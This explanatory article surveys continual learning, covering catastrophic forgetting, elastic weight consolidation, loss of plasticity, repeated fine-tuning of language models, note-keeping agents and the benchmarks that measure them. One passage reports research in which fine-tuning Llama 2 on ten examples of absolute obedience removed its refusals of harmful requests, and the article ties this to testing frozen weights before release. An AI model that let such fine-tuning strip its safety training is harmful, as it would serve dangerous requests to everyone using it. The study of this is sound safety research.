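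Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, wanted one network of fixed size and no stored examples. They took the idea from studies of mice, in which learning a skill enlarges some of the connections between brain cells. The enlarged connections survive later learning, and when researchers selectively erased them, the mice lost the skill. The method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss for the new task:

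L = L_B + Σ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

- L_B is the ordinary loss on task B.
- wᵢ* is the value that weight i had at the end of task A.
- Fᵢ measures how much weight i matters to task A. It is approximately the curvature of A's loss, meaning how sharply the loss rises as that weight moves away from wᵢ*.
- λ sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one.

Each term pulls a weight back toward its old value like a spring, and the springs are stiffest on the weights that matter most. In the two-weight example, A's loss is (w₁ − 1)². Its curvature is 2 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, so only w₁ gets a spring. The table compares this with a cruder method that puts equally stiff springs on both weights, using λ = 2.

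| After training on B | w₁ | w₂ | Output on A (should be 1) | Output on B (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No springs | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Equal springs on both weights | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits, with a different fixed shuffling of the pixels for each task. With plain training, the networks forgot the earlier shufflings. Holding every weight equally close to its old value prevented them from learning new ones properly. With elastic weight consolidation, they learned the new tasks and retained the old ones, and errors rose only modestly as tasks accumulated. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments and also found much less forgetting with elastic weight consolidation, though the networks learned new tasks slightly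 less well.

The Atari results were more mixed. A network trained on ten games in turn could score at most 10, with one point for each game it played at human level. With plain training, its total never reached 1. With the springs, the network learned several games, but it also had a module for recognising which game was on, some weights of its own for each game and a short-term store of recent play. Another weakness of the springs is that the formula treats each weight separately. If task A depended only on the sum of two weights, the network could safely raise one and lower the other by the same amount, but both springs would resist the change.

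None of these methods can give a network capacity it lacks. Tasks A and B together require the weights 1 and 2. If a third task needed the answer 5 for the input (0, 1), the network could learn it only by getting one of the others wrong.

### Continual ImageNet

Besides forgetting earlier tasks, a network can gradually lose its ability to learn new ones, as Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. The group, at the University of Alberta, included Rich Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson".

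They turned ImageNet into a long sequence of easy tasks. In each task, the network learned to tell apart two of the thousand categories, such as cats and houses. They trained it on 600 small images of each category and tested it on 100 others of each. For each new pair, they kept the network's weights except those leading into the two output units, which they reset. The tasks were equally hard on average, and the network was never tested on old pairs, so a falling score could only mean that it was getting worse at learning.

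The networks were up to 88% accurate on early tasks. By the 2,000th, they did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers and only adds up weighted pixels, and some did worse. An earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reported a fall from 89% to 77%. Training step size affected when the decline began, but the researchers found a severe drop across many network designs and settings.

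They then tried a task closer to what a robot might face. A simulated ant with eight powered joints learned by reinforcement learning to walk forward quickly, while the floor's friction changed every 2 million time steps. PPO, the standard learning method, did well until the first change and then kept getting worse. In another run with constant friction, the ant improved for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every attempt. Researchers normally stop such experiments at about 3 million steps, which would explain why they had missed the problem.

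The ant's training data changes even though the floor does not, because an agent's experience changes with its behaviour. Dohare and colleagues say the ant suffered from both forgetting and loss of plasticity. It forgot a good way of walking and then could not learn one again.

### What changes inside the network

Only the network's starting weights differ between the first task and the 2,000th. Dohare and colleagues found that these weights changed in three ways as plasticity declined.

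Some units die during training. In many networks, a unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. If training makes that sum negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. A small change in its weights then doesn't affect the output, so their gradient is zero and the unit stays dead. On a long series of shuffled-digit tasks, up to a quarter of the units died.

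The weights also grow, which tends to slow learning. The units become more alike, so a layer with hundreds of units may supply only a few different signals. That can be enough for the current task but leaves less to build on for the next.

Several popular techniques made the problem worse. Adam, a standard way of adjusting the size of each training step, left about 60% of units dead. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also made the problem worse, though none of the three changes accounted for its effect. Later work also points to more than one cause. *The Dual Nature of Plasticity Loss in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes networks that can no longer fit new examples from those that fit them well but do increasingly badly on test cases.

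### Resetting the least useful units

Since a fresh network learns well, one remedy is to keep a small part of the network fresh. Continual backpropagation, the method that Dohare and colleagues propose, adds a few operations to each ordinary training step:

1. For every unit, multiply the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights. A unit that outputs 0.5 through weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.
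2. Update the unit's usefulness score, which is a running average: new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × contribution.
3. At long intervals, pick the unit with the lowest score in a layer. Give it new random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero, so that the change does not disturb what the network already does.
4. Protect the new unit from replacement for a fixed number of steps, because its score starts at zero.

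Replacement is rare. In one experiment the rate was 0.00001 per unit per step, or about one new unit every 200 steps in a layer of 512 units.

On Continual ImageNet, networks trained this way kept their ability to learn across all 5,000 tasks. By the end they reached their best accuracy after ten passes through the images, whereas a new network needed about 125. When combined with L2 regularization, a penalty that pulls every weight slightly towards zero, the method also kept the ant walking on changing floors with little or no decline.

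Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting learning needs a random ingredient as well as gradient descent. Their evidence is good but not uniform. On Continual ImageNet, L2 regularization, which adds no randomness, also kept the network learning for at least 5,000 tasks. It was less effective on the shuffled digits, and on the ant task it kept the weights so small that the agent could not settle on a good way of walking. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) found that several remedies developed for other settings failed in on-policy learning, sometimes doing worse than no remedy, while a class of "regenerative" methods worked consistently.

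Continual backpropagation does not address forgetting. It scores units only by their usefulness on current data, so a unit that mattered for an old task can be among the first it reinitializes.

### Does the same happen to language models?

The networks in these experiments were small. Hernandez-Garcia, one of the researchers on the ImageNet study, later tested language models with two colleagues at the company Zyphra. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026), they trained eight models with between 5 million and 314 million weights, not counting the vocabulary table. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French and five other languages, and then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly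 it learned.

The larger models at first learned Vietnamese faster after each cycle, since practice with other languages helped. Eventually every model started to get worse. The two smallest declined right after the first cycle, and the one with 83 million weights only after the seventh. Training on all the languages mixed together did not prevent the decline in the three smallest models, so abrupt changes of task are not essential to it. The onset roughly followed a power law:

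T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

Here P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion weights, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This fits what Springer and colleagues found earlier, that models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens.

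Scale alone therefore delays the problem but does not remove it. However, the effect was small enough that differences between languages often hid it, and the formula comes from models far smaller than commercial ones. If we extend the formula to a model with 100 billion weights, the decline would begin after about 80 trillion tokens. That is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that loss of plasticity matters less for models trained once than for models that would keep learning for years.

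### Fine-tuning a language model again and again

Forgetting appears much sooner. Hou and colleagues describe a study by Luo and others in which language models with 1 to 7 billion weights lost domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension as fine-tuning continued. They also cite results from TRACE, a benchmark of eight tasks, showing that fine-tuning a model on the tasks in succession weakens its general ability, its instruction following and the effects of its safety training.

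A chat model can stop refusing harmful requests after very little fine-tuning. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) repeated an attack on Llama 2, a chat model that had refused every harmful request in a standard test. After they fine-tuned it on ten examples that taught it to be an absolutely obedient agent, it refused none. They then fine-tuned it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals, and its refusal rate rose to about 99%.

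Ten examples could hardly have retaught the model what it had learned from training that typically uses more than 100,000, so most of that learning must have survived. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They argue that performance depends on both knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular kind of request. Fine-tuning can destroy task alignment while leaving most of the knowledge intact.

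They tested the idea with facts they had made up, so that they knew exactly what the model had seen:

1. They trained a model on short biographies of 100,000 invented people.
2. They fine-tuned it to answer questions about those people, which it did almost perfectly.
3. They fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 other invented people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original questions fell to about 10%.
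4. They took copies of the model at various stages, briefly retrained them on half of the original questions and tested them on the other half.

Retraining on the first half could not teach the model the answers to the second half. Yet after this retraining, copies of the model taken during the 150 steps of the collapse got nearly 100% of the second half right, and those taken at the end got 96%. The model had actually lost only about 4% of the knowledge.

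Freezing the layers nearest the input during fine-tuning raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, and no other technique tested without stored data exceeded 22%. Freezing layers is easy, but the model, which could answer nearly all of the old questions before fine-tuning, still lost more than half of its accuracy on them.

### Why some lost facts come back

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found cases in which a model's recall of old facts returned without retraining on them. They also used invented biographies. Half of the possible answers, such as cities, were used for people in group A and the other half for group B. After learning both groups, the model trained only on new people whose answers came from B's half. Its recall of the A facts collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined.

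The collapse happens because the model represents questions of the same kind similarly, so each training step on a new person shifts its responses to all similar questions in the same direction. Suppose the model is asked where someone from group A lives, and it scores Boston 5, Lyon 3 and Osaka 2, where Osaka is one of the new answers. If training adds 4 points to every new answer, Osaka scores highest, with 6, although the model still ranks Boston above Lyon. Subtracting those 4 points makes Boston the answer again.

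Training removes these shared shifts on its own because a standard component of the model keeps the internal signals at a fixed overall size. The larger the shift, the less of the signal is left for distinguishing one person from another. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shift makes it harder to tell them apart, so further training reduces it. The slow decline afterwards comes instead from small changes to individual facts that accumulate and do not reverse.

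Palit and colleagues confirmed this by subtracting the shared shift from the model's scores, which removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. They then tested OLMo 2, a language model with about a billion weights trained on real text. Facts it had already learned came back during fine-tuning on invented people with random answers. The old facts did not come back when the new facts were about real products, because the kind of product gives a clue to its manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful. In both cases, removing a single direction from the change in each block of weights restored most of the old facts. This is strong evidence about the mechanism, but it comes from one fairly small model, and the two kinds of new facts also differed in other ways.

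French describes an early measure of hidden memory based on how quickly a network relearns what it seems to have lost. By that measure, early networks often retained far more than their answers suggested, although later work showed that some of the forgetting was real.

### A model that rehearses its own text

Unlike earlier networks, language models can readily generate text like the text they learned from. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, used this ability to replace stored examples in replay. They trained a small model on four tasks in a row: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and a second type of addition. With ordinary training, each new task made the model forget the earlier ones. When they mixed in examples of the old tasks that the model had generated before learning the new one, it forgot nothing.

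The method also worked on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small chat model that they fine-tuned to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They gave the model only the marker that opens a text, and it produced text like its original training data, such as the start of a medical abstract or a Python program. During fine-tuning they penalised any change in the model's predictions on this generated text. The model learned Verilog and kept nearly all its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge.

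Replay failed when the model had no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million weights on a mixture of English and Spanish that was mostly English, using 17,000 tokens per weight. The model could then improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same size trained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The two-weight network had the same problem with a third task. This matters in practice because companies train small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight to make them cheap to run.

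In these experiments, larger models forgot less than smaller ones when they started from the same loss on their original data. Luo's finding that forgetting grew with size appears to conflict with this, but Luo tested ready-made models whose starting losses had not been matched.

### How people forget

People also forget old things as they learn new ones. In a 1959 study by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned different adjectives for the same syllables. They gradually forgot the first pairs. When McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a similar task, it lost the old pairs abruptly.

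The order of practice also affects people and standard neural networks differently. In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues had volunteers sort pictures of trees, using only the leaves in one setting and only the branches in another. Those who had practised one rule at a time for long periods did better on a later test that mixed the rules than those who had practised them mixed together. Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022) write that the opposite is true for standard networks.

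Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, found that people and neural networks have more in common than this suggests. About 300 people learned where six plants grow on a ring-shaped map in summer and in winter. A hidden rule linked the two locations. For example, a plant's winter location might always be 120 degrees clockwise from its summer one. The participants then learned six new plants and finally returned to the first six. Simple neural networks learned the same tasks in the same order.

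People learned a rule for new plants faster when it differed from the old rule by 30 degrees than when it differed by 180 degrees, but they were also more likely to apply it to the old plants by mistake. The networks were also more likely to make this mistake in the 30-degree condition, where they forgot the old rule completely, than in the 180-degree condition, where they did not forget it at all. Similarly, someone who speaks French will learn Italian faster than Korean, but is more likely to let Italian words slip into their French. Some people reused one rule for everything, which helped them learn but led to mistakes later, while others kept the plants separate and remembered them better but generalised less well.

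The human advantage is therefore that people usually forget gradually and can practise one thing at a time without seeing the old material again. Networks trained in the ordinary way can lose a whole well-learned skill within a few training steps unless old and new material are mixed. People are sometimes vulnerable too. In *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning*, volunteers learning a new movement lost an earlier one under some conditions but not others, which suggests that a skill becomes safe only after the brain has had time to consolidate it.

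French reports that rats can behave much like a simple network. Rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, and then after 8, showed no sign that having known the 40-second wait helped them relearn it. Rats that had learned both waits together could switch between them quickly. In 1995, James McClelland and colleagues proposed one explanation, that higher mammals have two memory systems. The hippocampus records new experiences quickly and replays them to the neocortex, which learns slowly, so the brain may mix old and new experiences itself.

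### Why developers train in rounds

Developers do this mixing by hand. According to Dohare and colleagues, continuing to train a network as new data arrive is usually ineffective, because the new data have either too much influence or too little. To add a lot of new material, developers have most often discarded the network and trained another on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. For smaller changes, they fine-tune the existing model and accept some risk of forgetting, or reduce that risk with replay. Hou and colleagues cite a method by Ibrahim and others that trained models with up to 10 billion weights on new collections of text. The models performed almost as well on the old text as before, because the training included a small share of it.

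All of this is easier when training happens in separate rounds. A developer can gather many kinds of data and shuffle them, whereas a model learning from its users would receive each conversation once, in whatever order people wrote. The Llama 2 experiment also shows why it matters for safety that developers can test one fixed set of weights before release. If a public model updated its weights after every conversation, any user could make it obedient with ten examples, and everyone else would then be using the altered model. Frozen weights prevent that, but whatever a model learns about a particular user or job then has to be stored elsewhere, such as in files that the harness keeps.

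## Agents that learn on the job by keeping notes

A new employee who learns that a client wants every report in German will remember it or write it down. An AI agent with frozen weights can still save a note to a file, and the harness puts that note into the context window whenever the agent starts work for that client. The network hasn't changed, but the note in its context leads it to write in German.

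Agents keep what they have learned in several places:

- The context window holds the current job and, while there is room, a full record of earlier ones. The largest windows take one or two million tokens, and two million is about 25 novels.
- When the window is nearly full, the model writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. Developers call this compaction.
- Saved notes are short facts that the harness loads at the start of every session. Longer documentation stays on disk, and the agent searches it when necessary.
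- Skill files contain instructions for one kind of job, such as how to test a certain program. The harness loads them only when such a job comes up.

*CLIN* (2023) describes an early agent of this kind from the Allen Institute for AI. The agent played ScienceWorld, a simulated world with tasks such as growing a plant, and updated a written memory between attempts. On repeated tries at the same task, it beat Reflexion, an earlier agent that also learned from its attempts, by 23 points. The memory also raised its score on the first try at a new task by 13 points.

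*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay from early 2026, compares this arrangement with human memory:

| | A person | An agent with frozen weights |
|---|---|---|
| In mind right now | About ten items | Up to a million tokens or more |
| Recent experience | The hippocampus keeps it for hours to weeks | Notes and files keep it until someone deletes them |
| Lasting knowledge and skill | Connections in the brain change over days | Weights change only when developers train a new version |

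An agent has far more room than a person in the first row, and it reads its files much faster than a person reads notes, but it lacks the step that turns recent experience into lasting skill. Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* compares such an agent with Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body to check later.

### A database that changes halfway

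*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) measures whether agents get better at a job by doing it. It has six jobs, each a series of 12 to 120 related problems. The jobs are fixing bugs in two software projects, monitoring radio signals, estimating survival rates from medical studies, forecasting furniture sales, playing poker against opponents with fixed habits, and answering questions about a database. Each job has patterns that a model cannot know from its training and has to discover.

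The database contains Amazon products and their reviews. The agent answers 40 questions about it in a row, such as how many verified purchases there are in Electronics. Nobody describes the database to the agent, and its design is confusing in realistic ways. Column names are abbreviations like "vrf", Electronics prices are in cents while the others are in dollars, and some product groups lack tables that others have. For each question the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct one earns

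1 − (queries used / 15)

An agent that already knows which table lists Electronics reviews, and that "vrf" marks verified purchases, needs one query and earns 0.93, while an agent that needs three queries to find this out again earns 0.80.

After question 20, the database goes through a migration. The dates of Musical Instruments reviews move into separate columns for year and month, and 30% of the old dates disappear. Electronics gets a new column with updated prices, but the old column stays, so a price query that worked before the migration still runs but returns an outdated price. An agent has to notice that something it learned correctly is no longer true.

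A high score does not prove that an agent learned anything, because a strong model may do well from the start. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, once with its memory and once with a reset before every problem, and calculate

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, earned 22.05 points on the 40 questions with memory and 8.20 without. Its gain was (22.05 − 8.20) / (40 − 8.20) = 43.6%, the highest of the 12 systems on this job. The formula subtracts what the model scored without memory, then divides by the most points it could have gained. Sonnet 4.6 often scored zero on a question when it worked without memory, so remembering the database helped more by preventing complete failures than by slightly reducing the number of queries.

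### Full records and selective notes

The table gives the average gain across all six jobs for the three models that Asawa and colleagues tested with more than one kind of memory.

| What the agent keeps | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full record, in the context window | 25.4% | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| The full record, summarised when long (Claude Code, or OpenAI's Codex) | 23.9% | 14.6% | not tested |
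| A notepad that the model rewrites as it works | 18.2% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| Mem0, which saves facts and retrieves the ten most relevant | not tested | 20.2% | not tested |
| ACE, a playbook that grows after each problem | not tested | 8.6% | not tested |

The simplest method, plain in-context learning, keeps everything in the context window. It gave the best result, a gain of 25.4% with Sonnet 4.6. With the same model, ACE cost more than three times as much to run and gained less than half as much. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats systems dedicated to managing memory. The results in the table mostly support this, but Mem0 matched plain in-context learning with GPT-5.4, the notepad did better with Gemini, and the margins of error are several points wide.

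Notes probably do worse than a full record because the model has to decide what to write down before it knows the next question. A full record is practical in the benchmark because the jobs are short, but an agent that answered a company's phones for a year could not fit every call in its context window.

A gain of 25.4% also means that even the best system missed about three-quarters of the improvement available to it. On the medical studies, nearly all the systems learned almost nothing. People might not achieve all of the available improvement either, but there is no way to tell yet. In late November 2026 Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, was still working on human scores for some of the jobs. The leaderboard on its *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed the same 12 systems, none with a model newer than GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7, which came out in March and April.

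### Lessons that do harm

Agents often formed a wrong belief about a job early on and kept acting on it, even after the benchmark had marked their answers wrong. Sometimes they instead gave the latest result too much weight. In the furniture job, an agent forecasting sales of a king-size bed in New York decided that its previous forecast had been too high, so it predicted flat sales, with 228 beds in 2039. A round later it decided that this had been too low and raised its 2039 forecast to 499. It had several years of sales history, but each round it reacted mainly to the previous round's result.

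An agent could also fail with the right information in its notes. In the medical job, the agent had to estimate survival for the same 36 groups of patients after each of 20 studies. The fifteenth study had not recorded the characteristics that defined 28 of the groups, but earlier studies had. The agent decided that those 28 groups did not apply, gave them all the study's overall average, and earned almost no points.

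Keeping notes can even make an agent perform worse than having no memory. Over 120 hands of poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) when it treated each hand as its first, but only 115 when it kept a notepad. Its opponent changed style four times, so with the notepad Sonnet may have kept using a strategy that suited an earlier style. With the full record in its context window, it did slightly better than with no memory.

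Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, found a similar problem in agents that repair code. When an agent used the same memory for every job, an instruction saved after one type of repair could lower its success on others. They tested each proposed skill by running code, filed it under the type of repair it came from, and loaded it only for repairs of that type. This raised the average score from 0.713 to 0.816. In a larger set of 27 runs with Qwen3-Coder-Next, agents with separate files scored 0.063 higher than agents with a single shared memory and 0.055 higher than agents that never updated their memory, so the shared memory was slightly worse than no updates at all.

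This resembles the interference that makes neural networks forget, and separate files work much like separate weights for each task. But an agent's old notes remain after it adds new ones, and a person can read and delete them.

Whether memory helps also depends on how much the tasks have in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared task sequences designed so that parts of earlier solutions would be useful later with sequences without this planned reuse. The first kind showed clear differences between memory designs. In the second, memory often helped little and sometimes did harm. *ContinualSkillBench* gave agents 100 connected tasks in each of five fields. Working through them in order generally helped, but the size of the benefit varied widely by model and field. A benchmark with no shared structure would thus make good memory systems look useless, while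 one built around shared structure may overstate how much they help in ordinary work.

### Twelve hours on one task

In Continual Learning Bench, an agent carries lessons from one short problem to the next. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), published by a ByteDance team in July 2026, instead studies how an agent improves during a single long task. Its 134 tasks cover science, software, optimisation, office work, mathematics and games, and take human experts 57 hours on average. The agent works on each task for at least 12 hours. It can test its own work freely and submit versions to a hidden judge that returns a score or comments.

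Zhu and colleagues recorded each agent's best score so far and averaged it over all the tasks. For each of the five models they tested, the average closely followed this curve:

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid / t)ᵇ)

- S(t) is the average score after t hours.
- Smax is the ceiling that the score approaches.
- tmid is the time at which the agent reaches half of that ceiling.
- b controls how sharply the score rises around tmid.

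Claude Opus 4.8 did best, scoring 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve. The curve matches these scores to within 0.2 points when Smax is 54, tmid is 0.85 hours and b is 1.1. With these values, the agent reached half its ceiling in about 50 minutes, and another 12 hours would add only about 1.5 points.

Zhu and colleagues propose that the curve is S-shaped because each part of a task the agent solves makes related parts easier, so progress depends on both how much it has solved and how much remains. If x is the fraction solved, the rate of progress is proportional to x·(1 − x), which is 0.09 when a tenth of the task is done, 0.25 at the halfway point and 0.09 again at nine-tenths. They also assume that harder parts take many times longer to find, so the rate is per doubling of time, not per hour. The explanation is plausible, but the good fit is weak evidence for it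 because three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well.

The curve is smooth only on average. On one task, an agent running GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves from the detectors' raw data. It submitted 224 versions in 12 hours, and only 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The biggest jump came after the judge's scores for separate parts showed that the agent's estimates of the black holes' speed and separation were the weakest. The agent stopped rewriting everything and worked on those estimates, and its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0.

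A rising curve like this could come from luck, because a best-so-far score can never fall and more attempts give more chances to raise it. To check, Zhu and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks in two ways, each with 12 hours per task. In one, it worked continuously. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, starting from nothing each time, and they counted the best. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, and the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1.

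The agent therefore benefits from its earlier work, but the comparison does not show how much of the 6.9-point difference comes from learning. An agent that keeps its files also keeps its half-finished program, and some programs may take more than two hours to build. Replacing the agent after two hours with a copy that had the program but no notes or history would separate the effects of learning and extra building time.

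A larger context window also helped. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher with a million-token window than with a 200,000-token one after two hours, and 4.4 points higher after twelve, although both versions could save files.

EdgeBench also measured how fast successive models learn. Zhu and colleagues chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts all scored around 7 points out of 100, and measured how much each model improved in two hours. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, gained about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025. Across the leading models, the gain doubled about every three months. Newer models did not always submit more often, but more of their submissions were improvements.

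The rise is steep, but it covers only seven months and 18 tasks, and it cannot continue for long on the same tasks because scores stop at 100. Similar first attempts reduce, but do not remove, the influence of what a model already knew, because a model that programs better will also make better use of the judge's comments. The measure therefore combines learning speed with general skill.

### Newer models and their notes

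Anthropic reported a more direct test of note-taking when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model played Slay the Spire, a deck-building video game, with and without files that persisted between sessions. The files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as they improved Opus 4.8's, and Fable 5 reached the last act three times as often. The ratios do not give the size of either improvement, and one game is a narrow test. Still, the results suggest that using notes is itself a skill that improves from one model to the next. The compact notation that GPT-6 Astra invented for the ARC-AGI-3 games also suggests this.

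Results from the autumn are less encouraging. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents a series of machine-learning problems, such as forecasting traffic or electricity use, with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from one problem to the next, while another started afresh on each problem. A quarter of the way through the time, the copies with memory led by an average of 24.0 points out of 100. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still did better with memory. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the newest models in the test, scored slightly lower at the end with memory than without.

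The early lead partly reflects the scoring, which gives an agent zero until it submits its first working solution. Kimi K3 submitted one 9.2 minutes sooner with memory than without. A copy without memory that had submitted nothing after seven minutes scored zero at that point. Memory saved time on these problems, which would be valuable in a real job, but it did not improve the final answers, perhaps because 30 minutes was enough for a strong agent to work out everything its memory could have supplied. Each comparison rests on one pair of runs, except for GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers tested three times.

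The time savings were also smaller for the strongest agents. On a measure that rewards finding good solutions early, memory added 20.9 points to Claude Sonnet 4.6's score and 7.5 to Opus 5's. This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because fresh copies of stronger agents leave less room for memory to help. But it means a better model will not always gain more from its notes.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), published in October, tests agents on longer professional jobs. Each of its 120 jobs has five linked assignments, and an agent must pass each one to unlock the next. In one job, for a team of chip designers, the agent first lists the bugs fixed in newer versions of a processor design. It then uses the list to find out why a counter gives wrong readings, adapts the fixes to the older chip, checks the chip's security and writes a notice for customers. Each assignment has about 27 requirements,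 and an agent that misses any of them fails the assignment.

The best system, Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 28 of the 120 jobs, with feedback and a second try after each failure. These results reflect how hard the jobs are. They don't measure how well agents learn, because the researchers did not test agents that reset between jobs, a comparison they say is needed. The surrounding software also mattered. The same six models averaged 28.2% in the Hermes-Agent harness and 16.8% in OpenClaw, although the two harnesses differ in more than how they handle memory.

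### Are notes enough?

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a huge problem for language models and predicted that nobody would solve it within a few years. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. The researcher Nathan Lambert thought "all we need to do is keep scaling systems" to get something indistinguishable from human learning.

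*Prosaic Continual Learning* gives the most detailed argument that agents can learn on the job by keeping notes. It estimates how long an agent could work before its notes filled its memory. Suppose the context window holds a million tokens, the agent reserves half of it for the current task, and each task adds 1,000 tokens of notes that must always stay in view. At ten tasks a day, the notes fill the other half after 50 days. By then, or soon after, the developer will have released a better model, which can read the old notes, shorten them and continue the work. If the agent added only 1,000 tokens a day, it could run for more than a year. These numbers are invented but conservative, since the agent can keep most details in files that it opens only when needed.

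The essay acknowledges that agents are not yet good at keeping notes. The task is hard because the model has to separate what it learned on the current job from what a fresh copy would already know, then write down only the former, briefly and clearly enough for the copy to use. The essay suggests training models directly for this, though its author had not tried it. After finishing a task, a model would write notes, and new copies would use them on similar and unrelated tasks. The reward would depend on how well all the copies did, with a penalty for long notes. Including unrelated tasks would teach a model when to ignore its notes, which is the skill that the poker player and the code-repair agents needed.

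Several readers replied that notes are good for facts but not for deep skill. One, using chess as an example, argued that a model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game from its context window and play it badly, but doesn't become as good as the best human players after seeing as many games as they have. Another compared relying on notes to feeling like a goldfish, and argued that experts differ from beginners because their knowledge has become part of how they think. The author answered that an agent could write down its mistakes and the reasons for them, so that each new copy would play better than the last. The author also suggested that people may need long-term memory only because they can keep so few things in mind at once.

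The experiments support the readers more than the author, though not decisively. Memory helped most where agents could write down the lesson in a few words, such as which column contains the price. It helped much less where they had to form a judgement from many cases, as with the poker opponents and the medical studies. But poor notes may have caused those failures, and in 2026 models were improving quickly. The experiments also don't cover anything like a year in one job, which is the situation Patel's objection concerns. He gives the example of his own editors, who became good by noticing many small things over time.

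Some readers who think that deep skill requires changed weights still expect notes and long context windows to be enough to automate much office work. Notes also have practical advantages for that work. A company can keep its private information in files that never enter a developer's training data, and it can move them to a new model the day it comes out. An agent with good notes can already build up knowledge continually, but nobody has yet shown that it can build up skill in the same way.

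Notes work least well for physical skills. Shibhansh Dohare, who led the experiments on loss of plasticity, told Transformer that many people who discuss continual learning online think only of language models, while academic researchers also think of robots. A robot can note that a floor is slippery, but written instructions for adjusting eight joints many times a second would be of little use to it.

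A fair test of the dispute would give two copies of a model the same experience, let one keep notes, train the other's weights on that experience, and compare them on later work. Asawa and colleagues didn't test any system that changes its weights, but they hope others will add such systems to the benchmark.

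## Proposals to let a model's weights keep learning

Taking notes does not change an agent's network. To make the network itself learn on the job, researchers have to stop new training from erasing old skills and make training work on whatever experience the agent encounters. Replay, penalties for changing important weights, and continual backpropagation each address part of this problem. Newer proposals for language models change the network's design, the answers it trains on, or when it trains.

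### A network whose parts learn at different speeds

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) note in *Nested Learning* that most networks change at two speeds. In a transformer, attention responds to every new token but keeps nothing once the context ends, while the feedforward blocks, which store much of what the model learned in training, never change after release. The researchers, most of them at Google, wanted networks that also change at speeds in between, and cite the brain, where fast rhythms handle the senses and slow ones help to consolidate memories.

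Their continuum memory system replaces each feedforward block with a chain of blocks, each of which feeds the next:

output = block₃(block₂(block₁(input)))

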